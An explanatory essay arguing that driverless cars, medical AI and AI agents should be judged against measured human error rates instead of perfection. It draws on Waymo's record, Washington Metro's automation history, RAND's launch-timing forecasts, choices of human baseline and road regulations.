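# Judging AI Agents Against Human Performance Instead of Perfection

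## What is the zero-error standard, and what is proposed in its place?

The zero-error standard is the demand that an automated system make no serious errors, or leave service after making one. A few written rules contain it, but it appears more often in how officials, managers and the public react when a machine fails. Some researchers, doctors and road-safety officials consider this a double standard, because human drivers, doctors and train operators make serious errors every day and mostly keep working. They propose comparing a machine's measured error rate with that of people doing the same job, and then managing the errors that remain. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars and medicine, but the argument now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that act over several steps with little or no human approval of each one.

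The robotaxi company Waymo is a current example. By the company's own count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

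California banned Waymo's cars from freeways over repeated mistakes, even though they appear to have a better overall record than human drivers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department's stated reason was "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective work by Waymo, but the cars kept entering the zones. A person who kept driving into roadworks after a warning might well lose their licence too. A crash rate averaged over 270 million miles is also weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

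Washington's Metro is a clearer example of automation being rejected after a single event. In 2009, a Red Line train under automatic operation hit a stopped train, killing nine people and injuring 80, and officials ended automatic operation (The GW Hatchet, 2025). Investigators later determined that it had not caused the crash, but Metro did not restore it on every line until June 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025).

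### Three forms of the demand

Complaints about the zero-error standard tend to run together three demands that work quite differently.

The strictest form of the zero-error standard is **no errors before approval**, which requires an AI system to be fully accurate before it is released. Alaska's court system applied it to a chatbot that guides people through probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. The project was meant to take three months and took more than fifteen. "We need to be 100% accurate," Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, says in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Marz does not hold other software to this standard, and jokes with staff that they would never release anything if they did. The chatbot was an exception because people would act on its answers, and a wrong one could badly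 damage a family or an estate.

The team wrote 91 test questions, found them too slow to mark, and cut the list to 16, which is too few to establish 100% accuracy. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of what users ask, which they were not, a chatbot that is wrong one time in six would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. The court released the chatbot in January 2026 anyway, as NACM's *Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) confirms. So the demand for perfection probably delayed the launch without being the real condition for it.

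Another version is **a fixed accuracy threshold that nobody has checked against people**. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that people in the field sometimes informally quote human performance at 95%. The paper tentatively traces the number to tests of image recognition and to questions that ought to be trivial, and doubts that it is realistic. A 95% threshold would be far too low for landing aircraft. For reading difficult scans, it might be higher than any specialist achieves, and it would then keep out a machine that would have been an improvement, just as a demand for perfection would.

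Another demand is **withdrawal after any error**, which is what happened in Washington. It applies to a system already in service and ignores that system's record. Requiring a pause of a few weeks while investigators find the cause is a much weaker demand than requiring sixteen years of manual driving.

### Who holds it

Very few written rules require zero errors. Road law mostly sets the standard at a good human driver's performance. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a standard that allows some risk to remain.

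The older rules are similar. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) checked UN, European Union, British and German texts for two ideas of safety. These were absolute safety, where no risk is tolerable, and relative safety, where a sufficiently low risk is tolerable. They found the relative idea in the UN, EU and British texts. Britain's 2024 Act, for instance, calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

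Germany is a partial exception. Under its 2022 implementing regulation, authorities must revoke a vehicle's permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, that is a standard no vehicle on a public road could meet. But another paragraph of the same regulation allows danger up to the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues are less worried that someone will enforce the strictest of these three standards than that manufacturers won't know which one applies.

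Medical writing often comes close to the zero-error standard without making it a rule. *Virtual medicine*, a review of medical AI, warns that "even the slightest error" can deprive a patient of a life-saving opportunity, and recommends that an uncertain system hand the case to a human. That is sensible if the human is more likely than the system to be right about those cases, which would have to be checked.

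Some of the confusion comes from mistaking goals for standards. A goal of zero errors gives engineers something to work toward, and it becomes a zero-error standard only if someone makes meeting it a condition of deployment. Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the aim that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads, in 1997, but the country continued to license human drivers. Similarly, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists "a goal of zero at-fault loss events" among the safety targets a developer might choose.

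The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the highway safety offices of the US states, criticized the zero-error standard in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (July 23, 2026). The statement responded to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. GHSA chief executive Jonathan Adkins said that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless" while quietly accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He called for "progress, not perfection", as with seat belts and airbags, and for judging AVs by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video.

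Adkins names no rule that requires flawlessness, and road law contains few such rules. The complaint makes more sense as one about reactions to incidents. The same statement asks for officials to have the tools to monitor performance and identify emerging problems, so it is not a plea to leave the companies alone. The seat-belt comparison is a bit loose, because a seat belt mostly protects the person wearing it, while a driverless car can hit a pedestrian who never chose to ride in one.

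### The terms, with numbers

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy checks 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes two kinds of error. Minor errors cause a delay or a mild side effect, and serious errors put a patient in intensive care.

| | Pharmacists | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minor errors | 100 | 40 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 5 |
| Error rate, both kinds | 1.04% | 0.45% |
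| Weighted total, if one serious error counts as 50 minor ones | 300 | 290 |

*Exposure* is the amount of activity that an error count covers. Here it is 10,000 prescriptions; for cars, it is usually miles driven. The *error rate* is the number of errors divided by the exposure. The *human baseline* is the pharmacists' measured error rate, which the pharmacy compares with the machine's.

The machine makes far fewer errors overall, but it makes five serious ones against four for humans, a gap that could easily be luck. Because a plain count ignores how bad each error is, safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. To combine the two kinds of error, someone has to decide how many minor errors a serious one is worth. The machine comes out slightly ahead if the number is 50 but falls behind if it is above 60. The data cannot determine this number, so whoever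 chooses it has to defend the choice.

A *human-comparison bar* requires that the machine's measured rate of harm be no higher than that of specified people doing the same task in the same conditions. A related idea, *positive risk balance*, means that automation causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. At a weight of 50, the machine barely has a positive risk balance, and it would fail a bar based only on serious errors.

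*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards. A fair comparison measures machines and humans either both before safeguards or both after, so it is unfair to compare a machine working alone with pharmacists whose colleagues double-check their work.

A *risk budget* is a limit on how much harm, or how many weighted errors, the system may cause in a given period. The limit and the consequences of exceeding it are both set in advance. The pharmacy might allow 300 points a month and, above that, let the machine only make suggestions for a pharmacist to approve. At 290 points the machine could keep working as before, but one more serious error would restrict it to suggestions.

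Washington's Metro shows why these distinctions matter in practice. The GW Hatchet reports about 220 station overruns, where a train stops past its mark, on the Red Line between December 2024, when automatic testing began, and April 2025. The whole system had 144 in all of 2023, over far more train service. A safety watchdog recommended against extending automation to other lines. Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, responded in WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) that April's 30 overruns were not a safety issue and amounted to 99.99% reliability, which implies roughly 300,000 station stops. He added that no automatic train had run a red signal since December.

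Running a red signal can end in a collision, so Clarke was right to keep the two kinds of error apart, but the automated record should also be compared with what human operators would have done under the same conditions. Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025) reviews all 42 red signal overruns since 2021 and concludes that automatic operation could have prevented 6 of them. Only 19 of the 42 were on the main line, and 13 of those happened in modes of operation where automation would not have helped. With six preventable overruns across the whole network in a little over four years, a single line under human control would probably also have gone from December to April without a preventable overrun, so zero is about what the human baseline predicts. The later totals in Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red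 Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) fit this, with 14 red signal overruns in 2024, 11 in 2025, and 9 in the first five months of 2026, after automation had returned to every line.

### Three separate claims

The proposal to replace the zero-error standard is really three claims, and its supporters usually make them together:

1. **Compare with people.** The bar for a machine is what people achieve at the same task, and not perfection.
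2. **Measure the comparison.** Both error rates have to come from counting, over known exposure and at stated levels of severity, and not from impressions or anecdotes.
3. **Govern the remaining errors by a budget.** Someone decides in advance how much harm is tolerable and what happens when the system exceeds it.

One can support comparing AI agents with humans without measuring how often humans make mistakes. The "careful and competent" driver of British law is hypothetical, so there are no crash statistics for that driver. A regulator could apply the test through track trials and expert judgment without calculating a human crash rate. The Alaskan court similarly modelled its chatbot on a telephone helpline with human staff, but NBC News reports no figure for how often the staff get things wrong.

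It is just as coherent to give up on perfection but still require a system to do better than the average human. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that passengers should not expect the technology to work perfectly. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point for measuring safety, but thinks robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. A headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* calls the human driver bar "way-too-low". People who take this view still need the human rate as a baseline, since "ten times safer" has no meaning without it.

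An error budget doesn't have to be based on human performance. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), a user declares beforehand how many wrong actions are tolerable, and the method turns that number into a rule for when a group of AI agents may act and when it must defer. In the paper's tests, rival methods at their default settings used between 18% and 82% of the same budget while automating nearly everything. No human error rate enters the calculation, so the user has to justify the budget's size in some other way.

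The claims are separate, so an objection to one can leave the others intact. If people can't agree whose performance is the human baseline, that undermines the first two claims but not the budget. AI developers already use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some compare their models with human performance and others with competitors' models. A company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline can count and compare errors without learning how its own model compares with people.

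Adkins speaks for the advocates in road safety. For AI agents, Isaac Ben-Israel argues in The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence* that requiring proof of absolute safety is "effectively a demand that the technology shouldn't advance", when the usual alternative is people who get tired, distracted and sometimes dishonest. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, in an essay he discussed on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), calls Waymo's results a public health breakthrough. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), part of a dispute over testing AI on laboratory safety, proposes assessing how much safer the whole workplace becomes when an imperfect agent is added.

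Among the critics, Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the car industry's definitions of acceptable risk give developers "an outsized vote" on what counts as acceptable. Zipper (2026), writing in Bloomberg CityLab, disputes the claim that rules slowing driverless cars are in effect killing people. In medicine, *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* argues that doctors treat individuals, not populations, so even a system with 90% accuracy implies systematic harm to many patients. But the same arithmetic applies to a physician who is right 90% of the time, so the objection can work only if it rests on the physician's responsibility for each patient, which an error rate does not measure.

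## What does it cost to wait for a nearly perfect machine?

The main argument against the zero-error standard is that waiting also harms people. If a driverless car is already safer than the drivers it would replace, some of the people who die in crashes while regulators wait for a better one could have lived.

The basic calculation multiplies annual road deaths by the share of miles the new cars would drive and by the reduction in the death rate on those miles. If 40,000 people die each year and the cars would drive 10% of miles at half the current death rate, each year without them means 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2,000 deaths that they would have prevented.

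The 10% is the weak number, because no fleet starts with that share of the miles driven. The US had 36,640 road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. That implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Waymo (2026) counted just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company's total through June was 271 million. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo drives about 0.006% of the national total. If people drove those miles at the average death rate, about two people a year would die, so cars with half that rate would save about one life a year.

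A one-year ban on Waymo could lead to thousands more deaths in the long run. If the fleet grows along the same curve but starts a year late, the country misses a year's worth of prevented deaths from the period when the cars are everywhere. If a late starter can catch up, the loss is much smaller. The argument therefore depends mostly on how a delay now would affect adoption decades later.

Recent estimates depend just as heavily on adoption. In *JAMA Surgery*, Armaan Malhotra and colleagues forecast injuries rather than deaths over the next decade. According to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, they estimate that driverless cars would avert 67,000 injuries if they drove 1% of US miles and were 50% safer than people. That rises to over a million if the cars reach 10% of miles by 2035 and are 80% safer. The higher estimate is about fifteen times the lower one;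 safety accounts for only a factor of 1.6, and adoption accounts for the rest. Malhotra told Howe, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, that the higher figure would take "a monumental effort".

Advocates of driverless cars run the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, which applies the calculation to Washington, a city that does not yet permit driverless ride-hailing. They assume driverless cars would cover 10% of miles and reduce deaths on those miles by 85%. Applied to the city's 52 road deaths in 2024, this gives four preventable deaths a year. Using their figure of 25 deaths for 2025 would cut the answer to two. The 85% is also a reduction in injury crashes, but they apply it to deaths. They start counting in January 2023 and assume the cars already covered 10% of miles then, although Waymo did not begin testing in the city until April 2024.

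### The RAND forecast

The best-known version of the argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute. It compares rules that would let consumers use driverless cars once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the calculation in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user first chooses how total driving would grow without driverless cars and how the safety of ordinary cars would change, and the model calculates the deaths in each future year from these choices. The user then chooses when driverless cars arrive, how fast they spread, how much extra driving they cause, how safe they are at launch, how quickly they improve, and whether older ones can receive later upgrades. The model recalculates yearly deaths with these cars on the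 road, and the difference is the number of lives saved or lost.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. The 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In many cases the long-term gain was more than half a million lives, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

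RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

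Launching self-driving cars early saves more lives than waiting because the cars become much safer and more widely used sooner. Very little of the difference comes from the first few years. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of miles prevent about 200 of 40,000 deaths a year. When they are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles, they prevent 28,800.

Kalra and Groves say that the model works out what a user's assumptions imply and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, so its 500 scenarios should not be treated as 500 pieces of evidence. Under all three rules, the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, so an early launch can do worse than waiting only if it somehow damages what comes later. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do nearly as well if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which they thought implausible. RAND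 disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-car company, and said that this had no influence on the report.

Mozes (2017), in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, reports that Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative". In 2026, the association's chief executive was asking for "progress, not perfection".

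As a forecast, the early-launch scenario was wrong about both the speed of adoption and the quality of the cars. It had consumers buying driverless cars in 2020. Waymo instead grew as a taxi service, which was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It is still a tiny part of American driving, but by the company's own count, its cars outperform human drivers by far more than the 10% the scenario assumed at launch.

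### Does deployment make the cars safer?

Kalra and Groves expected driverless cars to learn mostly by driving, so a larger fleet would improve faster. Groves told Mozes that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment".

Waymo's record doesn't fit this very well. The Washington dashboard cites studies that found 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and 79% fewer over 56.7 million. Waymo's own figure was 82% at both 220 million and 270 million miles. On injury crashes, the cars would have met a 75% bar before they had driven enough miles to matter nationally. Getting there took years, since Google was already testing its cars on the road in 2015, but it didn't require a mass market.

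Waymo may have kept learning from later miles even though the percentages stayed flat. The totals are cumulative, so a recent improvement would barely change them, and the company has been adding new cities, which may be harder. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) attributes design lessons to that experience, such as the need to pair cameras with other sensors. The company may have used its experience to drive in more places at about the same crash rate. But experience doesn't guarantee that a known fault gets fixed. Waymo's cars kept entering freeway construction zones after the company's corrective work in May.

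Deployment is more clearly necessary for proving that a car is safe. Kalra calculated in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car matches the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far, and 10,000 cars would need six weeks. A regulator who requires proof of near-perfection before any wide release may therefore be asking for evidence that only a wide release can produce.

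### Could early crashes delay the later benefits?

Kalra thought the right bar for launching was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She warned that a major backlash against a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", which might cause the greatest loss of life of all.

The two RAND scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose that an early launch either saves 1.1 million lives or provokes a backlash that ends driverless cars until after 2070 and saves nobody, while a late launch saves 580,000 with no risk of backlash. Waiting then saves more lives on average only if the chance of a backlash is above about 47%. If the backlash only delayed the launch to 2040, the result would be about the same as waiting, apart from the early crashes.

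So far the reaction has been much milder than that. General Motors closed its Cruise robotaxi company in December 2024, after a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept expanding. One industry's experience over a few years is limited evidence, and people might react very differently to a fault that killed many people in one day.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) responds to the claim that any work that slows automation harms those who die in the meantime. It argues that safety also depends on the cars behaving in ways the public accepts, because otherwise people will not use them. That is a good reason to spend some time on how a car behaves around school buses or police, but not to wait for perfection.

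### Will makers keep improving after they pass the bar?

A company that has met the legal requirement may see little reason to spend more on safety. Kalra wrote in 2016 that makers might build cars "only as safe as required instead of as safe as possible".

A low bar could wipe out most of the benefit if it stopped the cars from improving after launch. If they eventually drive 80% of miles, they would save 3,200 lives a year out of 40,000 by staying 10% safer than people, and 28,800 by becoming 90% safer. Nearly nine-tenths of the eventual saving depends on that improvement, so if a low bar really did prevent it, a strict one would be worth a long wait.

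Waymo is evidence against the worst version of this worry, since it went well past a 10% improvement. But it is one company, with a wealthy parent and a reputation to protect as it enters new cities. A later entrant competing on price may behave differently. The obvious remedy is to allow cars at a modest safety standard and raise that standard on a published schedule, which keeps pressure on makers to improve without making passengers wait for a nearly perfect car.

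### What would happen without the cars?

The harm from a delay depends on how safely people drive in the meantime, and that is changing. US road deaths fell from 41,025 in 2023 to 36,640 in 2025, and deaths in the first quarter of 2026 were 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. The drop from 2023 to 2025 was more than twice the 2,000 deaths in the opening calculation, and driverless cars drove too few miles to explain it.

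Some of the benefits of robotaxis don't require automation. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that the average American vehicle is over twelve years old, while robotaxi fleets are likely to stay much newer. Making the same trips in newer ordinary cars could bring a significant part of the benefit.

Extra driving is a bigger problem for the calculation. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that convenient robotaxis will increase total driving, so deaths per mile could fall without deaths per person falling. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile someone used to drive in their own car, at half the death rate per mile, it prevents no deaths. If its death rate were 82%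 lower, it would still prevent 64% of the deaths despite the extra miles.

A safety standard may not be the cause of the delay. In *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, de Rugy (2026) argues that delay does harm, but blames it mainly on labor unions, which by one count make up 78% of the organizations opposing driverless cars, and to a lesser extent on trial lawyers. In Washington, the transport department missed a legal deadline for a safety study, and a councilmember later declined to advance a bill. Judging the cars against human drivers instead of requiring zero errors would not have removed these obstacles.

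### Launching before the cars are as good as people

In 2016, Kalra also considered a bolder policy of allowing cars that are "not quite there" and accepting more crashes at first. If early use speeds up improvement enough, total deaths could still be lower. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* describes a similar tradeoff in road testing, where developers knowingly expose the public to a small risk because success could save an immense number of people.

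Suppose the cars launched under this policy are 10% more dangerous than human drivers and drive 1% of miles for five years. They cause 40 extra deaths a year, or 200 in all. The mature fleet in the earlier example saves 28,800 people a year, or 79 a day, so the early launch saves lives overall even if it brings that fleet forward by only three days.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, ask how heavily to discount benefits that are distant and may never arrive. Discounting doesn't change the answer much here. If the benefit is thirty years away, a 3% annual discount and an even chance of failure reduce it to about a fifth, so the launch has to bring the fleet forward by twelve days instead of three. A test this easy to pass would justify nearly any harm today if someone predicted a large enough benefit later, and the people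 making that prediction will often be the ones selling the cars.

Koopman and Widen's better objection is that the policy transfers risk from future road users to present ones, and a pedestrian hit by an immature car gets nothing in return. They cite the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which came much sooner than one would expect from human death rates. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving agreed in 2017, saying that authorities cannot justify licensing automated systems unless the systems promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) also argues that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, but that human driving becomes hard to defend once they are.

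One reasonable reply to this objection is that society already lets teenagers learn on public roads, although they crash more than experienced drivers, because nobody becomes experienced otherwise. But learners start with a supervisor, and a company can likewise put a trained safety driver in its car. It can also start on roads where the car already drives better than people. Given those options, it is hard to see why pedestrians should accept a worse driver to benefit people crossing the road in 2060.

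### When the argument holds

The argument against waiting is strongest when a self-driving car already causes less harm than the driving it would replace, on the same kinds of road, and only a demand for further safety keeps it out of use. The case for allowing the car then doesn't depend on a forecast, because it saves lives in its first year even if it never improves. Estimates of hundreds of thousands of lives saved do depend on forecasts that an early start will bring wide use sooner, that manufacturers will keep improving the cars, and that extra driving will not cancel the gain.

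*AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an essay by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. The comparison also helps show where the results apply. Doctors who stop a trial early start giving the drug to patients like those in the trial, and Waymo's results come mostly from big-city streets. They make a good case for more Waymos in similar cities, a weaker one for Waymos on rural highways, and hardly any case for a different company's car.

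## Which human performance should be the bar?

"As good as a human" could mean as good as the average person who does the job, a careful and competent one, an expert, a team that checks its own work, or whoever would do the job if the AI agent didn't. Their error rates are very different, so the same agent can meet one of these standards and fall short of another.

A hypothetical AI system looks for broken bones in X-rays. It misses 20 of every 1,000 fractures and raises no more false alarms than people do.

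| Human baseline | Fractures missed per 1,000 | Does the machine pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average emergency doctor, including tired ones at the end of a night shift | 40 | Yes |
| Careful, competent and rested emergency doctor | 30 | Yes |
| Specialist radiologist | 12 | No |
| Emergency doctor, with a radiologist rechecking every X-ray | 8 | No |
| Nurse working alone at a rural clinic | 70 | Yes |

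The team is only a little better than the radiologist alone, because people tend to miss the same faint fractures. If their misses were independent, the team would miss fewer than one in 1,000 fractures (0.030 × 0.012 = 0.00036).

A city hospital that replaced the team with this machine would raise its missed fractures from 8 to 20 per 1,000, while the rural clinic would cut its own from 70 to 20. The most useful baseline for deciding whether to install the machine is whoever would otherwise do the task, because that comparison shows whether patients gain or lose. It can't be the only bar, though, because a hospital could lower it by dismissing its radiologists.

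Sometimes the alternative to using an AI is a long wait for an expert. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggest that society might accept a diagnostic AI that is a little worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the AI makes diagnosis much faster. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the wait causes, which error rates alone don't measure.

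### Average drivers and careful ones

The average driver's record includes the crashes of people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and cause 30% of deaths. Sober drivers then cause 70% of deaths over 98% of miles, so their death rate per mile is 0.70 / 0.98, or 71% of the average. A driverless car with a death rate 20% below the average would have a rate 12% above that of the average sober driver.

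Koopman and Widen treat excluding drunk drivers from the human baseline as a policy decision, and there are reasonable arguments for either choice. Robotaxis replace some drunk driving, perhaps a disproportionate amount, because people take taxis home from bars. But a sober parent who switches to this car gets a worse driver than before.

The careful driver is a hard bar to define. A regulator could exclude drunk drivers, then tired ones, then anyone who was texting, then anyone who glanced away at the wrong moment. Each exclusion lowers the human crash rate. After enough of them, the only crashes left are those that nobody could have avoided, and the bar is close to the zero-error standard. Even careful drivers have lapses, and a fair baseline has to count them. A workable rule would exclude drivers whom the law already bars from driving, such as drunk ones, and include everyone else's ordinary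 lapses.

### What has to match

The bar has to specify the conditions as well as the person, because the same person's error rate varies with conditions. Koopman and Widen say that a fair baseline for driving has to account for the driving environment, the vehicle, the driver, and the people who might get hurt.

Their example for the environment comes from Pennsylvania, where the death rate per mile on highways outside the Interstate system is about five times the rate on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. If the Turnpike rate is 1 and the other rate is 5, people who drive half their miles on each have an average rate of 3. A driverless car that uses only the Turnpike and has a death rate of 2 looks a third safer than human drivers, but its rate is twice that of human drivers on the Turnpike.

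The remedy is to weight the human death rate on each type of road by the machine's share of miles there, then add up the results. For a car that drives 90% of its miles on the Turnpike, the fair human baseline is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

The same method works for weather, darkness or the age of the driver, but it needs human data for every combination, and few places have good figures for wet secondary roads at dusk. Companies and ordinary drivers also report crashes differently. Koopman and Widen think the detailed baseline is achievable, though far from simple. They add that the minor corrections would be unnecessary for a machine ten or more times safer than people. Requiring that margin would make the regulator's job easier, but it would also mean rejecting a car that was three times safer because nobody had collected the human data.

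In other kinds of work, the equivalent of road type is the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 fractures are obvious and 200 are faint. The careful doctor misses 4 of the obvious ones and 26 of the faint ones, 30 in total. Now suppose an AI system handles only the obvious ones, passes the rest to the doctor, and misses 8 of its 800. The doctor would have missed only 4 of those 800, yet the AI's rate of 10 misses per 1,000 looks three times better than the doctor's 30. The doctor also appears to get much worse, with 130 misses per 1,000, because only the faint fractures are left.

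Developers usually, and rightly, start with the easiest work, so early comparisons with the overall human rate will tend to make the agent look better than it is.

The machine and the human drivers it is compared with also have to encounter similar people. A crash that bruises a 20-year-old may kill an 80-year-old, so a car in a university district will kill fewer people than an equally good one in a retirement town. Comparing a downtown robotaxi with all driving can also make it look worse than it is, because it passes many more pedestrians per mile than a commuter on a freeway.

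### When better brakes hide a worse driver

A driverless car can beat the human average even if its computer drives worse than a person. In a hypothetical case from Koopman and Widen, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than human-driven ones in the same conditions, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which all the automated cars have and many older cars lack. The same automated car would be safer with a person driving it.

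Suppose ordinary cars cause 100 deaths over a given distance. Over the same distance, a new car with better brakes causes 75 deaths with a person driving and 90 with a computer driving. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement over ordinary cars, even though the computer causes 20% more deaths than a human driver would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the safety gained from one technology offsets the harm done by another.

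Koopman and Widen cite some evidence that this can happen. In a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall, early adopters of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Even with it on, the cars were reportedly much safer than the US fleet. They link this pattern to systems that a human driver must supervise continuously, so it is weak evidence about robotaxis, which have no driver to become inattentive.

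Whether a regulator should use 75 or 100 as the bar depends on whether people can get the brakes without the computer. If they can, allowing the computer driver leads to 15 more deaths than selling the same car without it. If the passengers would otherwise travel in twelve-year-old cars, the drop from 100 deaths to 90 is a real benefit, even though it comes from the brakes and not the computer. A manufacturer should have to publish both comparisons, because the first measures the effect of the computer alone and the second measures the effect of the whole car.

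If a bank gives an AI agent a new fraud database and then compares the agent with clerks who never had one, the comparison mostly measures how much the database helps.

### Which human the road rules name

Five sets of road rules and recommendations compare automated driving with human driving, but they don't all use the same kind of human driver as the standard. Koopman and Widen quote the German ethics commission, and Nolte and colleagues quote UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU wording, which applies to fully automated vehicles. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* contains the newest UN wording.

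| Rule | The human it names | What the machine must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | "human driving" | Less harm |
| UN Regulation 157 | A "competently and carefully driven" vehicle | No higher risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A "manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations | No higher risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "careful and competent human drivers" | Equal or higher safety |
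| UN rules adopted in June 2026 | A "competent and careful human driver" | At least equal safety |

The German commission requires the machine to drive more safely than human drivers as a whole, including drunk ones. The car that was 20% safer than average would meet that standard but fail a test against sober drivers.

UN Regulation 157 sets a careful driver as the benchmark but, as Nolte and colleagues point out, doesn't tie the comparison to the conditions in which the system operates. The EU regulation requires comparable conditions, but its definition of unreasonable risk, as adopted in 2022 and before an amendment in March 2026, omits the words "competently and carefully". Nolte and colleagues attribute the UN wording to both regulations, which makes the EU's driver sound more careful than the EU text requires.

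A footnote in the EU regulation also gives manufacturers an indicative target for overall risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another method. A limit per hour is much easier for slow vehicles to meet. A shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour would meet it with one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the current US average for all driving, while a car that averages 50 would have to go 500 million miles per death.

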